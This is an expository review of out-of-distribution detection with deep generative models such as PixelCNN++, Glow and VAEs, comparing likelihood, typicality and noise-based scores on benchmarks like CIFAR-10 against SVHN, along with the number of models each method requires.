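# Out-of-Distribution Detection with Zero, One or Several Generative Models: Accuracy Against Training Cost

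## Detectors, benchmarks and how models are counted

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that differ from a machine-learning system's training data. An image classifier trained on ten classes of animals and vehicles will assign one of those classes even to a photograph of a house number, because it has no other possible outputs. A detector runs alongside the classifier and flags the photograph. Inputs count as in-distribution if they come from the same source as the training data, and as OOD otherwise.

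An early method of out-of-distribution detection fits a probability model to the training data and flags inputs that are improbable under that model. *Model-agnostic out-of-distribution detection using combined statistical tests* (Bergamin, Mattei and colleagues, 2022) traces this method to a 1994 paper by C. M. Bishop. For images, the model is usually a deep generative model, a neural network that learns the distribution of its data. The method fails on some standard image benchmarks, and the fixes that researchers have proposed differ widely in training cost: some train five generative models, some two, some one and some none. Whether the extra models improve accuracy depends on how one measures accuracy and what one counts as training cost.

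### From a score to a decision

*Out-of-Distribution Detection with Class Ratio Estimation* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) defines a detector by a score function s(x), which maps an input x to a single number, and a threshold ε. The detector classifies x as in-distribution if s(x) ≥ ε and as OOD if s(x) < ε. This score is higher for familiar inputs, so negating it gives an OOD score, which is higher for unfamiliar ones.

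Papers in this field mostly try to improve the score. The threshold depends on how many false alarms the user will tolerate, and it can be set using only held-out in-distribution data. A user who accepts 5% false alarms picks the value that 5% of held-out inputs exceed. Bergamin and colleagues take a similar approach with statistical tests. They compute the score on a validation set (3,000 images for most of their datasets) and give each new input a p-value, which is roughly the share of validation images with a higher OOD score. But choosing a good threshold can't make up for a weak score. When they applied a standard correction for false discoveries with a model of CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the test flagged only five images at significance levels below 0.2, and all five were in-distribution.

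A detector can judge one input or a whole batch. Batch detection assumes that all n inputs share a source and tests whether that source is the training distribution. This is easier because averaging the scores reduces noise. Suppose OOD inputs score half a standard deviation higher than in-distribution ones. That shift is very hard to detect on a single input, but the mean of 100 independent scores has a tenth of the standard deviation, so the same shift amounts to five standard errors. If one odd image arrives among 99 ordinary ones, the inputs do not share a source, and single-input detection is needed. Bergamin and colleagues call single-input detection the hardest setting, and its results should not be ranked alongside batch results.

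Detectors also differ in whether they need class labels. Zhang and colleagues argue against relying on labels with a thought experiment in which handwritten digits are labelled by whether the 100th pixel is black. A classifier trained on those labels would learn nothing about digits. Generative models avoid this problem because they can learn from the images alone.

### Three ways to assign a log-likelihood

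The log-likelihood of an image is the logarithm of the probability, or probability density, that a generative model assigns to it. Most of the likelihoods in the OOD literature come from three families of model, which compute them differently.

PixelCNN++ is an autoregressive model that predicts each pixel from the pixels above it and to its left. By the chain rule of probability, the product of these predictions is the probability of the whole image, p(x) = ∏ p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁). In *PixelCNN++* (Salimans, Karpathy and colleagues, 2017), the network outputs a mixture of a few bell-shaped curves for each colour value. The probability of the value 128, for example, is the area under the mixture between 127.5 and 128.5. Because pixel values are whole numbers, these areas are probabilities and the log-likelihood is exact. Scoring an image is quick because the network already has every pixel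 and can compute all the predictions in parallel, but generating a new image has to go pixel by pixel. Papers usually report results in bits per dimension, which is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability divided by the number of colour values. Lower is better. On CIFAR-10, PixelCNN++ reached 2.92 bits per dimension, or about 8,970 bits for an image of 3,072 values, compared with 8 bits per value in the raw file.

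Glow is a flow, a chain of invertible functions that turns an image x into a vector z of the same size. The density of z is easy to compute, since z follows a simple distribution such as a standard Gaussian. Kingma and Dhariwal (2018), in *Glow*, obtain the density of the image from the change-of-variables formula,

log p(x) = log p(z) + Σᵢ log |det(dhᵢ/dhᵢ₋₁)|,

where h₀ is the image, h₁, h₂ and so on are the outputs of the successive steps, and each determinant measures how much a step stretches or squeezes the space around its input. In one dimension, if z = 2x, the density at x is twice the Gaussian density at 2x. For large images a general determinant would be far too expensive, so the steps have a special form. A coupling step leaves half of the channels alone, then rescales and shifts the other half by amounts that a small network computes from the first. Its matrix of derivatives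 is triangular, and the log-determinant is just the sum of the logarithms of the scaling factors. The resulting log-density is exact, but it is the density of a continuous quantity, and pixels are whole numbers. Training therefore adds uniform noise to them, and the log-density of the noisy image, averaged over the noise, is a lower bound on the log-probability of the original. The difference is not trivial: when Salimans and colleagues replaced the exact treatment in PixelCNN++ with added noise, the figure on CIFAR-10 worsened from 2.92 to 3.11 bits.

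A variational autoencoder (VAE), the model that Kingma and Welling introduced in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (2013), yields only a bound from the start. It treats each image as the product of a hidden code z: draw z from a fixed prior p(z), then draw the image from a decoder network p(x|z). The likelihood is an integral over all possible codes, ∫ p(z) p(x|z) dz, which has no practical solution when the decoder is a neural network. A second network, the encoder q(z|x), guesses which codes could have produced x, and training maximises the right-hand side of

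log p(x) ≥ E_q[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)).

The first term rewards codes from which the decoder can reconstruct the image. The second is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another, and it penalises codes that stray from the prior. The gap between the two sides is also a Kullback–Leibler divergence, between the encoder's estimate and the true distribution of codes for that image. The encoder learned to make this estimate on in-distribution images, so the gap may be larger on unfamiliar ones. A low value can therefore mean either that the image is improbable or that the encoder's estimate is poor.

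Bergamin and colleagues trained all three kinds of model on CIFAR-10, using a VAE with three layers of codes, and measured 2.94 bits per dimension for PixelCNN++, 3.62 for Glow and 3.87 for the VAE. These figures are harder to compare because some are exact values and others are bounds. The difference matters less in detection, which depends on how one model ranks different inputs.

### The datasets

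Two dataset pairs recur throughout the literature, FashionMNIST with MNIST and CIFAR-10 with SVHN. MNIST, documented in *The MNIST Database* (LeCun, Cortes and Burges), contains handwritten digits. In *Fashion-MNIST*, Xiao, Rasul and Vollgraf (2017) built a drop-in replacement from the online shop Zalando's product photographs of items such as shirts, trousers, bags and ankle boots. They shrank the photographs to the size of MNIST digits, turned them grey and inverted them so that the background is near zero, as in MNIST. A detector can therefore hardly use image size, colour or background to tell the two datasets apart.

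CIFAR-10 contains photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles. *Reading Digits in Natural Images with Unsupervised Feature Learning* (Netzer, Wang and colleagues, 2011) introduced SVHN (Street View House Numbers), a set of digits cropped from Google Street View images, with wide variation in font, colour and lighting. The dataset also includes 531,131 somewhat easier digits beyond the standard training set.

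| Dataset | Content | Format | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | handwritten digits | 28×28, grey | 60,000 | 10,000 |
| FashionMNIST | clothing, shoes and bags | 28×28, grey | 60,000 | 10,000 |
| CIFAR-10 | animals and vehicles, 10 classes | 32×32, colour | 50,000 | 10,000 |
| CIFAR-100 | animals, plants, objects, people and scenes, 100 classes | 32×32, colour | 50,000 | 10,000 |
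| SVHN | digits from house numbers | 32×32, colour | 73,257 | 26,032 |

A harder test pairs CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-100. According to Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, both are labelled subsets of a larger collection, 80 Million Tiny Images. Some of their classes are similar, such as cats in CIFAR-10 and leopards and tigers in CIFAR-100. CIFAR-10's truck class excludes pickup trucks, which have their own class in CIFAR-100. Researchers call such a pair near-OOD, and they call CIFAR-10 with SVHN far-OOD.

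### AUROC

The usual measure of accuracy is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of OOD inputs a detector correctly flags against the share of in-distribution inputs it wrongly flags, at every threshold. The area equals the probability that a random OOD input gets a higher OOD score than a random in-distribution one, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

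As an example, three in-distribution inputs have OOD scores of 1, 2 and 4, and three OOD inputs have scores of 3, 5 and 6. There are nine ways to pair an in-distribution input with an OOD input, and the OOD input scores higher in all of them except the pair with scores 4 and 3. The AUROC is therefore 8/9, or about 0.89. A threshold that flags scores of 3 and above catches every OOD input but raises one false alarm, while a threshold of 5 raises no false alarms but misses one OOD input. AUROC summarizes these trade-offs across all thresholds, so even when it is high, the user still has to find a workable threshold.

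Detectors also score higher on this measure when they test images in batches. The combined test of Bergamin and colleagues, using a PixelCNN++ trained on FashionMNIST with MNIST as the OOD source, scored 0.937 on single images and 0.993 on batches of two.

By convention the in-distribution dataset comes first, so "CIFAR-10 against SVHN" means that the model learned CIFAR-10 and has to flag SVHN. Swapping the two makes a different test, and a result in one direction does not show how a method performs in the other. Bergamin and colleagues scored inputs by Glow's likelihood, treating low likelihood as suspicious, and got 0.063 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN but 0.99 for SVHN against CIFAR-10. For FashionMNIST against MNIST a Glow got 0.20, and above 0.999 in reverse. The reverse direction is not always easier. When they scored each input by the size of the gradient of its log-likelihood with respect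 to the model's parameters, their VAE got 0.81 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN but only 0.10 for SVHN against CIFAR-10.

Flagging high likelihoods instead of low ones would raise the AUROC on SVHN from 0.063 to 0.94, because the SVHN image gets the higher likelihood in about 94% of pairs. This reversal works only for SVHN. Bergamin and colleagues tested the same CIFAR-10 Glow on other sources, including CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits that they shrank to 32×32 pixels by three different methods. The last column below shows the AUROC from flagging high likelihoods, which is one minus the measured value.

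| OOD source for the CIFAR-10 Glow | AUROC, low likelihood suspicious | AUROC after the flip |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.06 | 0.94 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| CelebA, bilinear resizing | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| CelebA, Lanczos resizing | 0.76 | 0.24 |
| CelebA, nearest-pixel resizing | 0.94 | 0.06 |

With nearest-pixel resizing, flipping the score turns a good detector of faces into a very poor one. The change in resizing alone, which mostly affects how sharp the portraits look, raises the original score's AUROC from 0.53 to 0.94. If half of the OOD inputs came from SVHN and half from these sharper portraits, the AUROC would be the average of the values for the two sets, 0.50, with or without the flip. Picking the right sign requires knowing the OOD source, but detectors are meant for cases where the source is unknown.

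### Counting models

The model count is the number of deep generative models that must be trained for one in-distribution dataset. A detector that compares two PixelCNN++ models has a count of two, so a user with ten separate in-distribution datasets may have to train twenty models. Zhang and colleagues list published detectors with counts from zero to five. The count is useful mainly because it is easy to read off a method's description, but it is only a rough measure of how much computation training takes. It does not reflect model size, so the PixelCNN++ models that Bergamin and colleagues used for grey and colour images each count as one, although the grey model had 32 filters per layer and the colour model had 160 and five times as many blocks per stage.

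A detector that uses no generative model can still take a lot of computation to train. Zhang and colleagues' detector uses none, but they train an ordinary classifier for 1,000 passes through the data, with a large network for colour images. Their stronger version also needs 300,000 auxiliary images from outside the in-distribution dataset. These come from 80 Million Tiny Images, the parent collection of both CIFAR sets, with the CIFAR classes removed. Other detectors rely on a network that somebody else pretrained. The count leaves out this pretraining, the largest training computation of all, because the user doesn't run it.

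Tuning is harder to account for. Bergamin and colleagues saved a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 at two points in its training. Both versions had a test log-likelihood of 3.62 bits per dimension, but a score that they derived from the model's gradients reached an AUROC of 0.79 on SVHN with one version and 0.69 with the other. A developer could not use the likelihood to choose between them, and choosing by the AUROC on SVHN would use OOD data that a detector should not need.

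Detectors also differ in how much computation they need for each test input. PixelCNN++ and Glow need one pass through the network to score an image, and a VAE needs one for every code it samples. Gradient-based scores add a backward pass, which Bergamin and colleagues ran one image at a time because standard software does not separate the gradients of images in a batch. Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in many small steps, may send a single input through the network many times, so a detector with a model count of one can still be the slowest to run. Users of diffusion models measure this computation in function evaluations, one for each pass.

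## One model scored by its likelihood

Bishop's 1994 rule is the simplest detector that uses a generative model. It flags every input whose density under a single trained model falls below a threshold, because a classifier has seen few examples in regions of low density and its predictions there deserve little trust.

### The 2018 finding

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested the rule on modern models and found that they can assign higher likelihood to out-of-distribution images than to in-distribution ones. A small Glow trained on CIFAR-10 scored 3.46 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10 test images but only 2.39 on SVHN (fewer bits mean higher likelihood), a difference of about 3,300 bits per image. A Glow trained on FashionMNIST scored 2.96 bits per dimension on FashionMNIST test images and 1.83 on MNIST digits.

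Nearly the whole SVHN histogram lay toward higher likelihood, so outliers did not cause the gap. SVHN also had the higher likelihood throughout training, so stopping early would not have helped. A PixelCNN and a VAE showed the same pattern. The CIFAR-10 Glow assigned a blank mid-grey square 0.59 bits per dimension, a higher likelihood than any of the datasets received. Nalisnick and colleagues note that Choi and Jang had independently found the SVHN result with Glow, and that Hendrycks and colleagues had found PixelCNN++ unreliable for detecting outliers.

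*Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2020) later measured AUROCs for Glow and RealNVP, an older flow that also uses coupling steps. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (Kim and Yoon, 2026) measured them for Glow and ResFlow, a flow made of invertible residual networks.

| Model, scored by likelihood | CIFAR-10 against SVHN | SVHN against CIFAR-10 | FashionMNIST against MNIST | MNIST against FashionMNIST |
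|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealNVP (Kirichenko and colleagues) | 0.060 | 0.984 | 0.108 | >0.999 |
| Glow (Kirichenko and colleagues) | 0.055 | 0.991 | 0.133 | >0.999 |
| Glow (Kim and Yoon) | 0.081 | 0.992 | 0.736 | >0.999 |
| ResFlow (Kim and Yoon) | 0.026 | 0.997 | 0.880 | 0.979 |

All four flows fail to detect SVHN images when trained on CIFAR-10. PixelCNN++ does little better, with published scores between about 0.08 and 0.16. When trained on SVHN and tested on CIFAR-10, every flow in the table scores above 0.98, so someone who tested only a model of SVHN would conclude that Bishop's rule works.

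Results for FashionMNIST against MNIST are much less consistent. PixelCNN++ scored about 0.08, while the two Glows in the table differ by 0.6. Kim and Yoon enlarged the images to 32×32 and copied the grey channel three times, which may explain their higher figures, though they did not test this. VAEs vary even more, with scores of 0.165 (in *Out-of-distribution Detection via Frequency-regularized Generative Models*, 2022), 0.42 and 0.93.

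### Variance and entropy

To find the cause, Nalisnick and colleagues split Glow's log-likelihood into its two terms. SVHN images scored slightly lower than CIFAR-10 images on the density of the code z, as they should, but much higher on the determinant term. To test whether the determinant was responsible, they trained a "constant-volume" Glow, in which this term is the same for every image, and SVHN images still scored higher overall.

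The constant-volume model is simple enough to analyse. They approximated log p(x) by a quadratic around the average image, assumed that the two datasets share that average, and obtained

E_SVHN[log p(x)] − E_CIFAR-10[log p(x)] ≈ (12.3 α₁² + 6.5 α₂² + 14.5 α₃²) / 2σ².

Here σ² is the variance of the Gaussian for z, and each α depends on the network's weights for one colour channel. The three numbers show how much CIFAR-10's pixel variance, summed over the image, exceeds SVHN's in each channel. In the first channel, for example, the variance is 61.9 for CIFAR-10 and 49.6 for SVHN. Squares cannot be negative, so the formula gives SVHN the higher likelihood whatever the weights. In effect, SVHN images lie within the range of CIFAR-10 images, closer to the average image, where the density is higher.

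Two observations support this account. Pulling pixel values towards mid-grey, which shrinks their variance, raised the likelihood of both datasets. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained Glows left the gap almost unchanged, as expected if the weights hardly matter. But the derivation does not cover the ordinary Glow, and it ignores correlations between pixels. The results on resized CelebA portraits are also hard to explain this way, because changing the resizing method should alter the variance of individual pixels only a little, yet it had a large effect on Glow's AUROC.

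Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, gave a more general account. For an in-distribution source P, an OOD source Q and a model p_θ,

E_P[log p_θ] − E_Q[log p_θ] = KL(Q‖p_θ) − KL(P‖p_θ) + H(Q) − H(P),

where H is entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. Bishop's rule needs the left side to be positive. A model that fits P well makes KL(P‖p_θ) small, and KL(Q‖p_θ) should be large because Q is unfamiliar. If Q has much lower entropy than P, however, the entropy terms can outweigh both.

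Nalisnick and colleagues found that SVHN images need 2.06 bits per dimension under a Glow trained on SVHN and 2.39 under one trained on CIFAR-10, so the penalty for using the wrong model is about 0.33 bits. SVHN's entropy is about 1.4 bits per dimension lower than CIFAR-10's, which more than offsets that penalty. Both differences are estimates, since neither Glow fits its data perfectly. Low entropy goes with simple images, which is why some detectors correct the likelihood for image complexity.

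### What flows learn

The entropy account leaves open why the penalty is so small. A model that had learned what animals and vehicles look like should give house numbers a far lower likelihood. Kirichenko and colleagues found an answer in the coupling steps. Each step computes a scale s and a shift t from the visible half of the values and updates the hidden half by

y = (x_hidden + t) · exp(s).

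The determinant term is the sum of the s values, so training favours large values of s. A large s also magnifies x_hidden + t, which lowers the density of z unless x_hidden + t is close to zero. The network therefore has to make −t a good prediction of the hidden pixels, and an image gets a high likelihood when the network can predict its hidden pixels from its visible ones.

In RealNVP's early steps, the visible and hidden pixels alternate like the squares of a checkerboard. A hidden pixel surrounded by black pixels is probably black, whether the image shows a shoe or a handwritten digit. A small RealNVP trained only on FashionMNIST, which contains no digits, predicted the hidden pixels of MNIST digits well.

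When Kirichenko and colleagues hid the top or bottom half of the image instead, the first step predicted the hidden half poorly, but later steps reconstructed it almost perfectly, even for digits. The first step had encoded information about the top half into the bottom half, and the second step decoded it.

They then tried to block both shortcuts. In one experiment, they split the image into quadrants, so that information had to pass through several steps before it could help predict the quadrant it came from. In another, they made the network that computes s and t pass its information through a narrow layer of 10, 50 or 100 values. With either change, the average likelihood of FashionMNIST became higher than that of MNIST. The narrow layer lowered the likelihood of MNIST and left that of FashionMNIST the same. For flows trained on CelebA, the changes narrowed the gap, but SVHN still scored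 slightly higher than CelebA.

The flows had enough capacity to separate CIFAR-10 from SVHN. A RealNVP did so cleanly when Kirichenko and colleagues trained it to raise the likelihood of CIFAR-10 and lower that of SVHN. But it gave CelebA about the same likelihood as CIFAR-10, so the separation did not extend to a third dataset. RealNVP also did better on features from a pretrained image classifier than on pixels, reaching 0.73 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN.

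Coupling steps can't be the whole explanation, because PixelCNNs and VAEs don't have them and also fail. The point about local prediction may still apply to PixelCNN++, which can also predict a pixel from its immediate neighbours.

### Misestimation, and why no test is always best

*Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) attributes the failure to misestimation, meaning that the model's density is wrong. CIFAR-10 contains no house numbers, so its true density on images of them should be close to zero, and a model that assigns them a high density has estimated it wrongly.

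A model can fit its test data well and still fail as a detector, because a very small error is enough. Suppose a model fits CIFAR-10 as well as Glow does and gives the house numbers in SVHN practically no density. Blending in 1% of a Glow trained on SVHN adds only log₂(1/0.99), or 0.015 bits, to the more than 10,000 bits needed for each CIFAR-10 image. An SVHN image now has at least a hundredth of the density that the SVHN model gives it, so it needs at most 6.6 bits more than under that model. With the figures above, the blended model needs about 10,600 bits for a CIFAR-10 image and 6,300 for a house number. The original model separates the two datasets perfectly, but the blend rates nearly all house numbers as more likely than CIFAR-10 images, and comparing the two models' likelihoods on CIFAR-10 test data would not reveal this.

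Kirichenko and colleagues also proved that, for any bounded density and any finite set of OOD images, another density agrees with it on every training image and is arbitrarily high on the OOD images. The two densities have the same training likelihood, so the architecture and training procedure determine where the extra density goes. The explanations are therefore more compatible than they first appear. The error barely raises the training loss, a flow's bias toward local prediction places it on smooth images, and the low entropy of SVHN turns a small share of misplaced probability into a very high density.

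In *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020) argue that the failure need not reflect a bad model, because a model's region of highest density need not coincide with its typical set, where nearly all of its samples fall. Nobody knows the true density of CIFAR-10 at an image of a house number, so the question can't be settled directly.

Better density estimation would not produce a detector that works for every OOD source. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath proved that no method can guarantee better-than-chance performance without assumptions about which OOD sources matter. For example, any continuous score has an AUROC of 0.25 when the OOD source consists of the half of in-distribution inputs that look most familiar by that score, even though this source differs from the training distribution. If the OOD source is known and has density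 q, the best test compares q(x) with the in-distribution density p(x). Because q changes with the source, no single test is best against every OOD distribution.

### Better density models, worse detectors

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, turn this into a general criticism of likelihood scores. The odds that an input is OOD depend on the ratio q(x)/p(x), which p(x) alone does not determine. Density also depends on how one records the data. Rescaling brightness non-linearly can change which images have the highest density, but it does not change the ratio, because it multiplies p and q by the same factor at each image.

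Their simplest example is one-dimensional. In-distribution values follow a Gaussian with mean 0, OOD values follow one with mean 2, and both have variance 1. The model is also a Gaussian with variance 1, but its mean μ can vary. Setting μ = 0 matches the in-distribution data perfectly and gives an AUROC of 0.855. Moving μ to −1 makes the model fit that data less well but raises the AUROC to 0.919, and the limit as μ goes to minus infinity is 0.921. The perfect model gives equally low likelihood to values equally far above and below 0, although OOD values are mostly high. A model with a very low μ separates the two groups better because it gives higher values lower likelihood across nearly all the data.

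Li and colleagues found the same conflict in real data. They fitted one Gaussian per class to a classifier's features for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They then degraded the model by gradually replacing its measured covariance with the identity matrix, which ignores how the features vary together. The likelihood of in-distribution images fell, while the AUROC for detecting images from classes outside the training set rose at every step.

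They also trained RealNVP models of several sizes on CelebA and used them to detect CIFAR-10. The models with the lowest likelihoods were poor detectors, but beyond a certain point, higher likelihood made detection worse. Likelihood on held-out data is therefore a poor criterion for choosing a detector. Likelihood-based detection can still fail with newer architectures. A Diffusion Transformer trained on ImageNet used its diffusion loss, which approximates a bound on the likelihood, to detect photographs of plants and animals from iNaturalist fairly well, but it failed badly on images of textures.

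Part of the difficulty is that a likelihood depends on distinctions the user may not care about. Li and colleagues imagine training data with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If dogs and cats are equally common, each dog breed is 100 times rarer than each cat breed, and a model that has learned the breeds will give every dog a lower likelihood than any cat. A user who wants to detect other animals would do better with a model that has only two categories, dog and cat, but choosing that model requires knowing what should count as OOD.

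Most of the paper is about classifiers, which Li and colleagues criticise on similar grounds. A classifier learns only what separates its own classes. They trained one on CIFAR-10's aeroplanes, cats and trucks and tested it on dogs. Scoring each image by the distance of its features from those of the training classes gave an AUROC of 0.537, because the dogs' features fell close to those of the cats. Larger pretrained networks did better, but even for the largest, they estimated that features that don't separate in-distribution and OOD images lowered AUROC by more than 0.05 on a near-OOD version of ImageNet. They call this loss irreducible, which is too strong because they estimated it with a linear classifier, and a non-linear one might separate more.

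### SPEM: adding noise instead of retraining

Kim and Yoon tried to improve the likelihood score without changing the flow. If OOD images score too high because their entropy is low, adding noise should help by raising their entropy. They first added Gaussian noise to SVHN images only. With a Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC rose to nearly 1 once the noise had a standard deviation of about 0.01.

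A real detector does not know which images are OOD, so their method, Semantic Proportional Entropy Manipulation (SPEM), adds more noise to images that look less familiar. A ResNet-152, an image classifier pretrained on ImageNet, turns each training image into a vector of features, and SPEM stores these vectors. For a new image it finds the highest cosine similarity λ to any stored vector, adds noise with standard deviation 0.4(1 − λ), and scores the noisy image by the flow's likelihood. Kim and Yoon also tested a version that throws the image away and gives the flow only the noise, as well as a detector that uses λ alone. Their AUROCs with ResFlow were:

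| Pair | Likelihood | SPEM | Noise only | λ alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 against SVHN | 0.026 | 0.992 | 0.994 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-100 against SVHN | 0.028 | 0.936 | 0.946 | 0.953 |
| CIFAR-10 against CelebA | 0.635 | 0.983 | 0.988 | 0.989 |
| FashionMNIST against MNIST | 0.880 | 0.921 | 0.944 | 0.945 |
| SVHN against CIFAR-10 | 0.997 | >0.999 | >0.999 | >0.999 |

SPEM reverses the failure on SVHN, and with Glow it also raises CIFAR-10 against SVHN from 0.081 to 0.977. But judging by the last two columns, the flow seems to contribute little. When it receives only noise, it can only measure the noise's strength, which is λ in another form. On the four harder pairs in the table, λ alone does slightly better than either version of SPEM. Kim and Yoon acknowledge this and do not claim to beat λ alone.

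They argue that the flow helps when similarity is less informative. To test this, they replaced λ with random values that separate the two sources with an AUROC of only 0.759. SPEM then scored 0.816 for SVHN against CIFAR-10. The plain likelihood of the same kind of flow reaches 0.997 on that pair, so here the added noise destroyed most of the information in the likelihood. SPEM does better on corrupted MNIST digits, but its gains over λ are small. It scores 0.992 against 0.983 for changes in brightness, and slightly below λ for rotated digits.

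SPEM uses only one generative model, but each test image must also go through the ResNet-152 and be compared with every stored training vector. A user who already runs those steps could omit the flow on the benchmark pairs above without losing accuracy.

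## One model tested for typicality

Bishop's rule flags only low densities, so it accepts images of house numbers when a CIFAR-10 model assigns them higher density than it assigns to CIFAR-10 images. A typicality test uses the same single trained model but flags both unusually high and unusually low densities.

### Where samples lie

In high dimensions, the point of highest density can be a place where samples almost never fall. One example is a standard Gaussian in 784 dimensions, one for each pixel of an MNIST image. Every coordinate has mean 0 and variance 1, so a sample's squared distance from the origin averages 784, and its distance is close to √784 = 28. More than 99% of samples lie at distances between 26 and 30. The log-density at distance r is a constant minus r²/2, so it is 784/2 = 392 nats higher at the origin than at distance 28. (A nat is the unit of log-likelihood for natural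 logarithms, about 1.44 bits.) This makes the density at the origin roughly 10¹⁷⁰ times higher.

The difference in volume explains this. The density at distance 14 is e²⁹⁴ times higher than at distance 28, but a thin shell of radius 14 has 2⁷⁸³, or about e⁵⁴³, times less volume than an equally thin one of radius 28. Since probability is density times volume, the inner shell has about e²⁴⁹ times less probability.

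In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019), Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues suggested that deep generative models behave in the same way. A Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 gives house numbers a high likelihood, but its samples never look like house numbers. An all-black image had the highest density of any input they had tried on a FashionMNIST model, but the model never generated one.

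Information theory has a name for the region where the samples do fall. The entropy H of a distribution p is the average of −log p(x) over its samples. A sequence of N independent inputs belongs to the typical set if its average negative log-likelihood is within a small tolerance ε of the entropy:

H − ε ≤ (1/N) Σ −log p(xₙ) ≤ H + ε.

For large N, nearly every sequence drawn from p satisfies this condition. A single image can satisfy it too, because its log-likelihood is a sum over hundreds or thousands of pixels. For the 784-dimensional Gaussian and N = 1, the condition reduces to |784 − r²|/2 ≤ ε, which describes a shell around radius 28. The negative log-likelihood of a sample has a standard deviation of about 20 nats, so the origin, which is 392 nats from the entropy, is about 20 standard deviations from typical.

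### The test and its batch version

To test a batch of M images, Nalisnick and colleagues compute

ε̂ = | (1/M) Σ −log p(xₘ) − H |

and flag the batch if ε̂ is too large. With M = 1 this is the distance between one image's negative log-likelihood and the entropy. They set the threshold by drawing 50 random batches of size M from 5,000 held-out in-distribution images, computing ε̂ for each, and taking the 99th percentile. All of this happens before deployment. At test time the detector needs one likelihood per image and a subtraction.

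The entropy of a neural network has no formula, so it has to be estimated. Averaging the negative log-likelihoods of the training images worked much better than averaging those of many images generated by the model. With the estimate from training images, a Glow trained on FashionMNIST flagged 69% of batches of 10 images and 100% of batches of 25 from NotMNIST, a set of letters in varied fonts. With the estimate from generated images, it flagged none. Using training images loosens the link with the theory, because the test then checks whether a batch has the usual likelihood of training data. This is the same as checking whether the batch belongs to the model's typical set only if the model's own samples have similar likelihoods.

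The results are shares of batches flagged, at a false-alarm rate of 2% or less, and cannot be read as AUROCs.

| Glow trained on | OOD source | 2 images | 10 images | 25 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | 64% | 100% | 100% |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| ImageNet | SVHN | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 20% | 74% |
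| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 14% | 100% | 100% |
| FashionMNIST | NotMNIST | 8% | 69% | 100% |

The typicality test lets a CIFAR-10 model detect a batch of ten SVHN house numbers, a large improvement on Bishop's rule. The improvement comes from flagging likelihoods that are too high as well as too low, and from averaging over the batch. The method of setting the threshold contributes very little. An ordinary t-test for a difference in mean likelihood did about as well, flagging 44% of the SVHN pairs.

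The detection rate depends heavily on the model. Of the models trained on FashionMNIST, the PixelCNN flagged 56% of pairs of MNIST digits, the VAE 37% and Glow 14%. On NotMNIST, the VAE flagged 99% of pairs, but the PixelCNN flagged about 1% at every batch size because it assigns almost the same likelihoods to the letters as to the clothes in FashionMNIST.

That failure shows the test's main limitation, which is that it uses only the batch's average likelihood. An OOD source with the same average as the training data will pass however large the batch. Nalisnick and colleagues found this with a Glow trained on CelebA, where the likelihoods of portraits and CIFAR images peak at nearly the same value. The CIFAR images had a smaller ε̂ than the held-out portraits, so any threshold that rejected them would also reject the portraits. A test that compares the whole distribution of likelihoods can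 do somewhat better when the averages are close. For a Glow trained on ImageNet, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which looks for any difference between two distributions, flagged 89% of the batches of 25 CIFAR-10 images, while the typicality test flagged 74%.

Distinguishing CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100 was even harder. The test flagged only about 20% of batches, even with 150 images per batch. Nalisnick and colleagues attribute this to CIFAR-10 being a subset of CIFAR-100, but the two datasets share no classes, although both were drawn from the same larger collection.

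### Typicality on single images

Morningstar, Ham and colleagues (2020), in *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, applied the typicality test to single images. With Glow, the test reached an AUROC of 0.870 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, while plain likelihood scored 0.064. Reversing the sign of the likelihood score would have given 0.936, so not knowing the direction in advance lowers the AUROC by about 0.07.

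The two-sided test is somewhat less accurate than likelihood alone when out-of-distribution images already receive low likelihood. On SVHN against CIFAR-10, typicality scored 0.970 and likelihood 0.990. On FashionMNIST against MNIST with a VAE, typicality scored 0.901 and likelihood 0.931. The images the test wrongly flags are the extremes of the in-distribution data, which in CIFAR-10 are photographs with very plain or very noisy backgrounds.

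A varied training set also creates a worse problem. CIFAR-10 images have a wide range of likelihoods, so OOD images that all fall near the middle of that range will look more typical than CIFAR-10 itself. Bergamin and colleagues found this with CelebA portraits resized by bilinear interpolation, where typicality with a CIFAR-10 Glow scored 0.39, below chance. With nearest-pixel resizing, it scored 0.89. Differences in resizing may therefore explain why Morningstar and colleagues got 0.848 on the same pair.

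### DoSE: several statistics from one model

Morningstar and colleagues argue that the likelihood is often the wrong quantity to test, because it adds terms that are more informative separately. Glow's log-likelihood is the log-density of the code z plus the log-determinant. If these terms are typically −10 and 30 for in-distribution images, and −20 and 40 for OOD images, both sums are 20. Neither Bishop's rule nor the typicality test could then tell the two sources apart, although either term alone would separate them.

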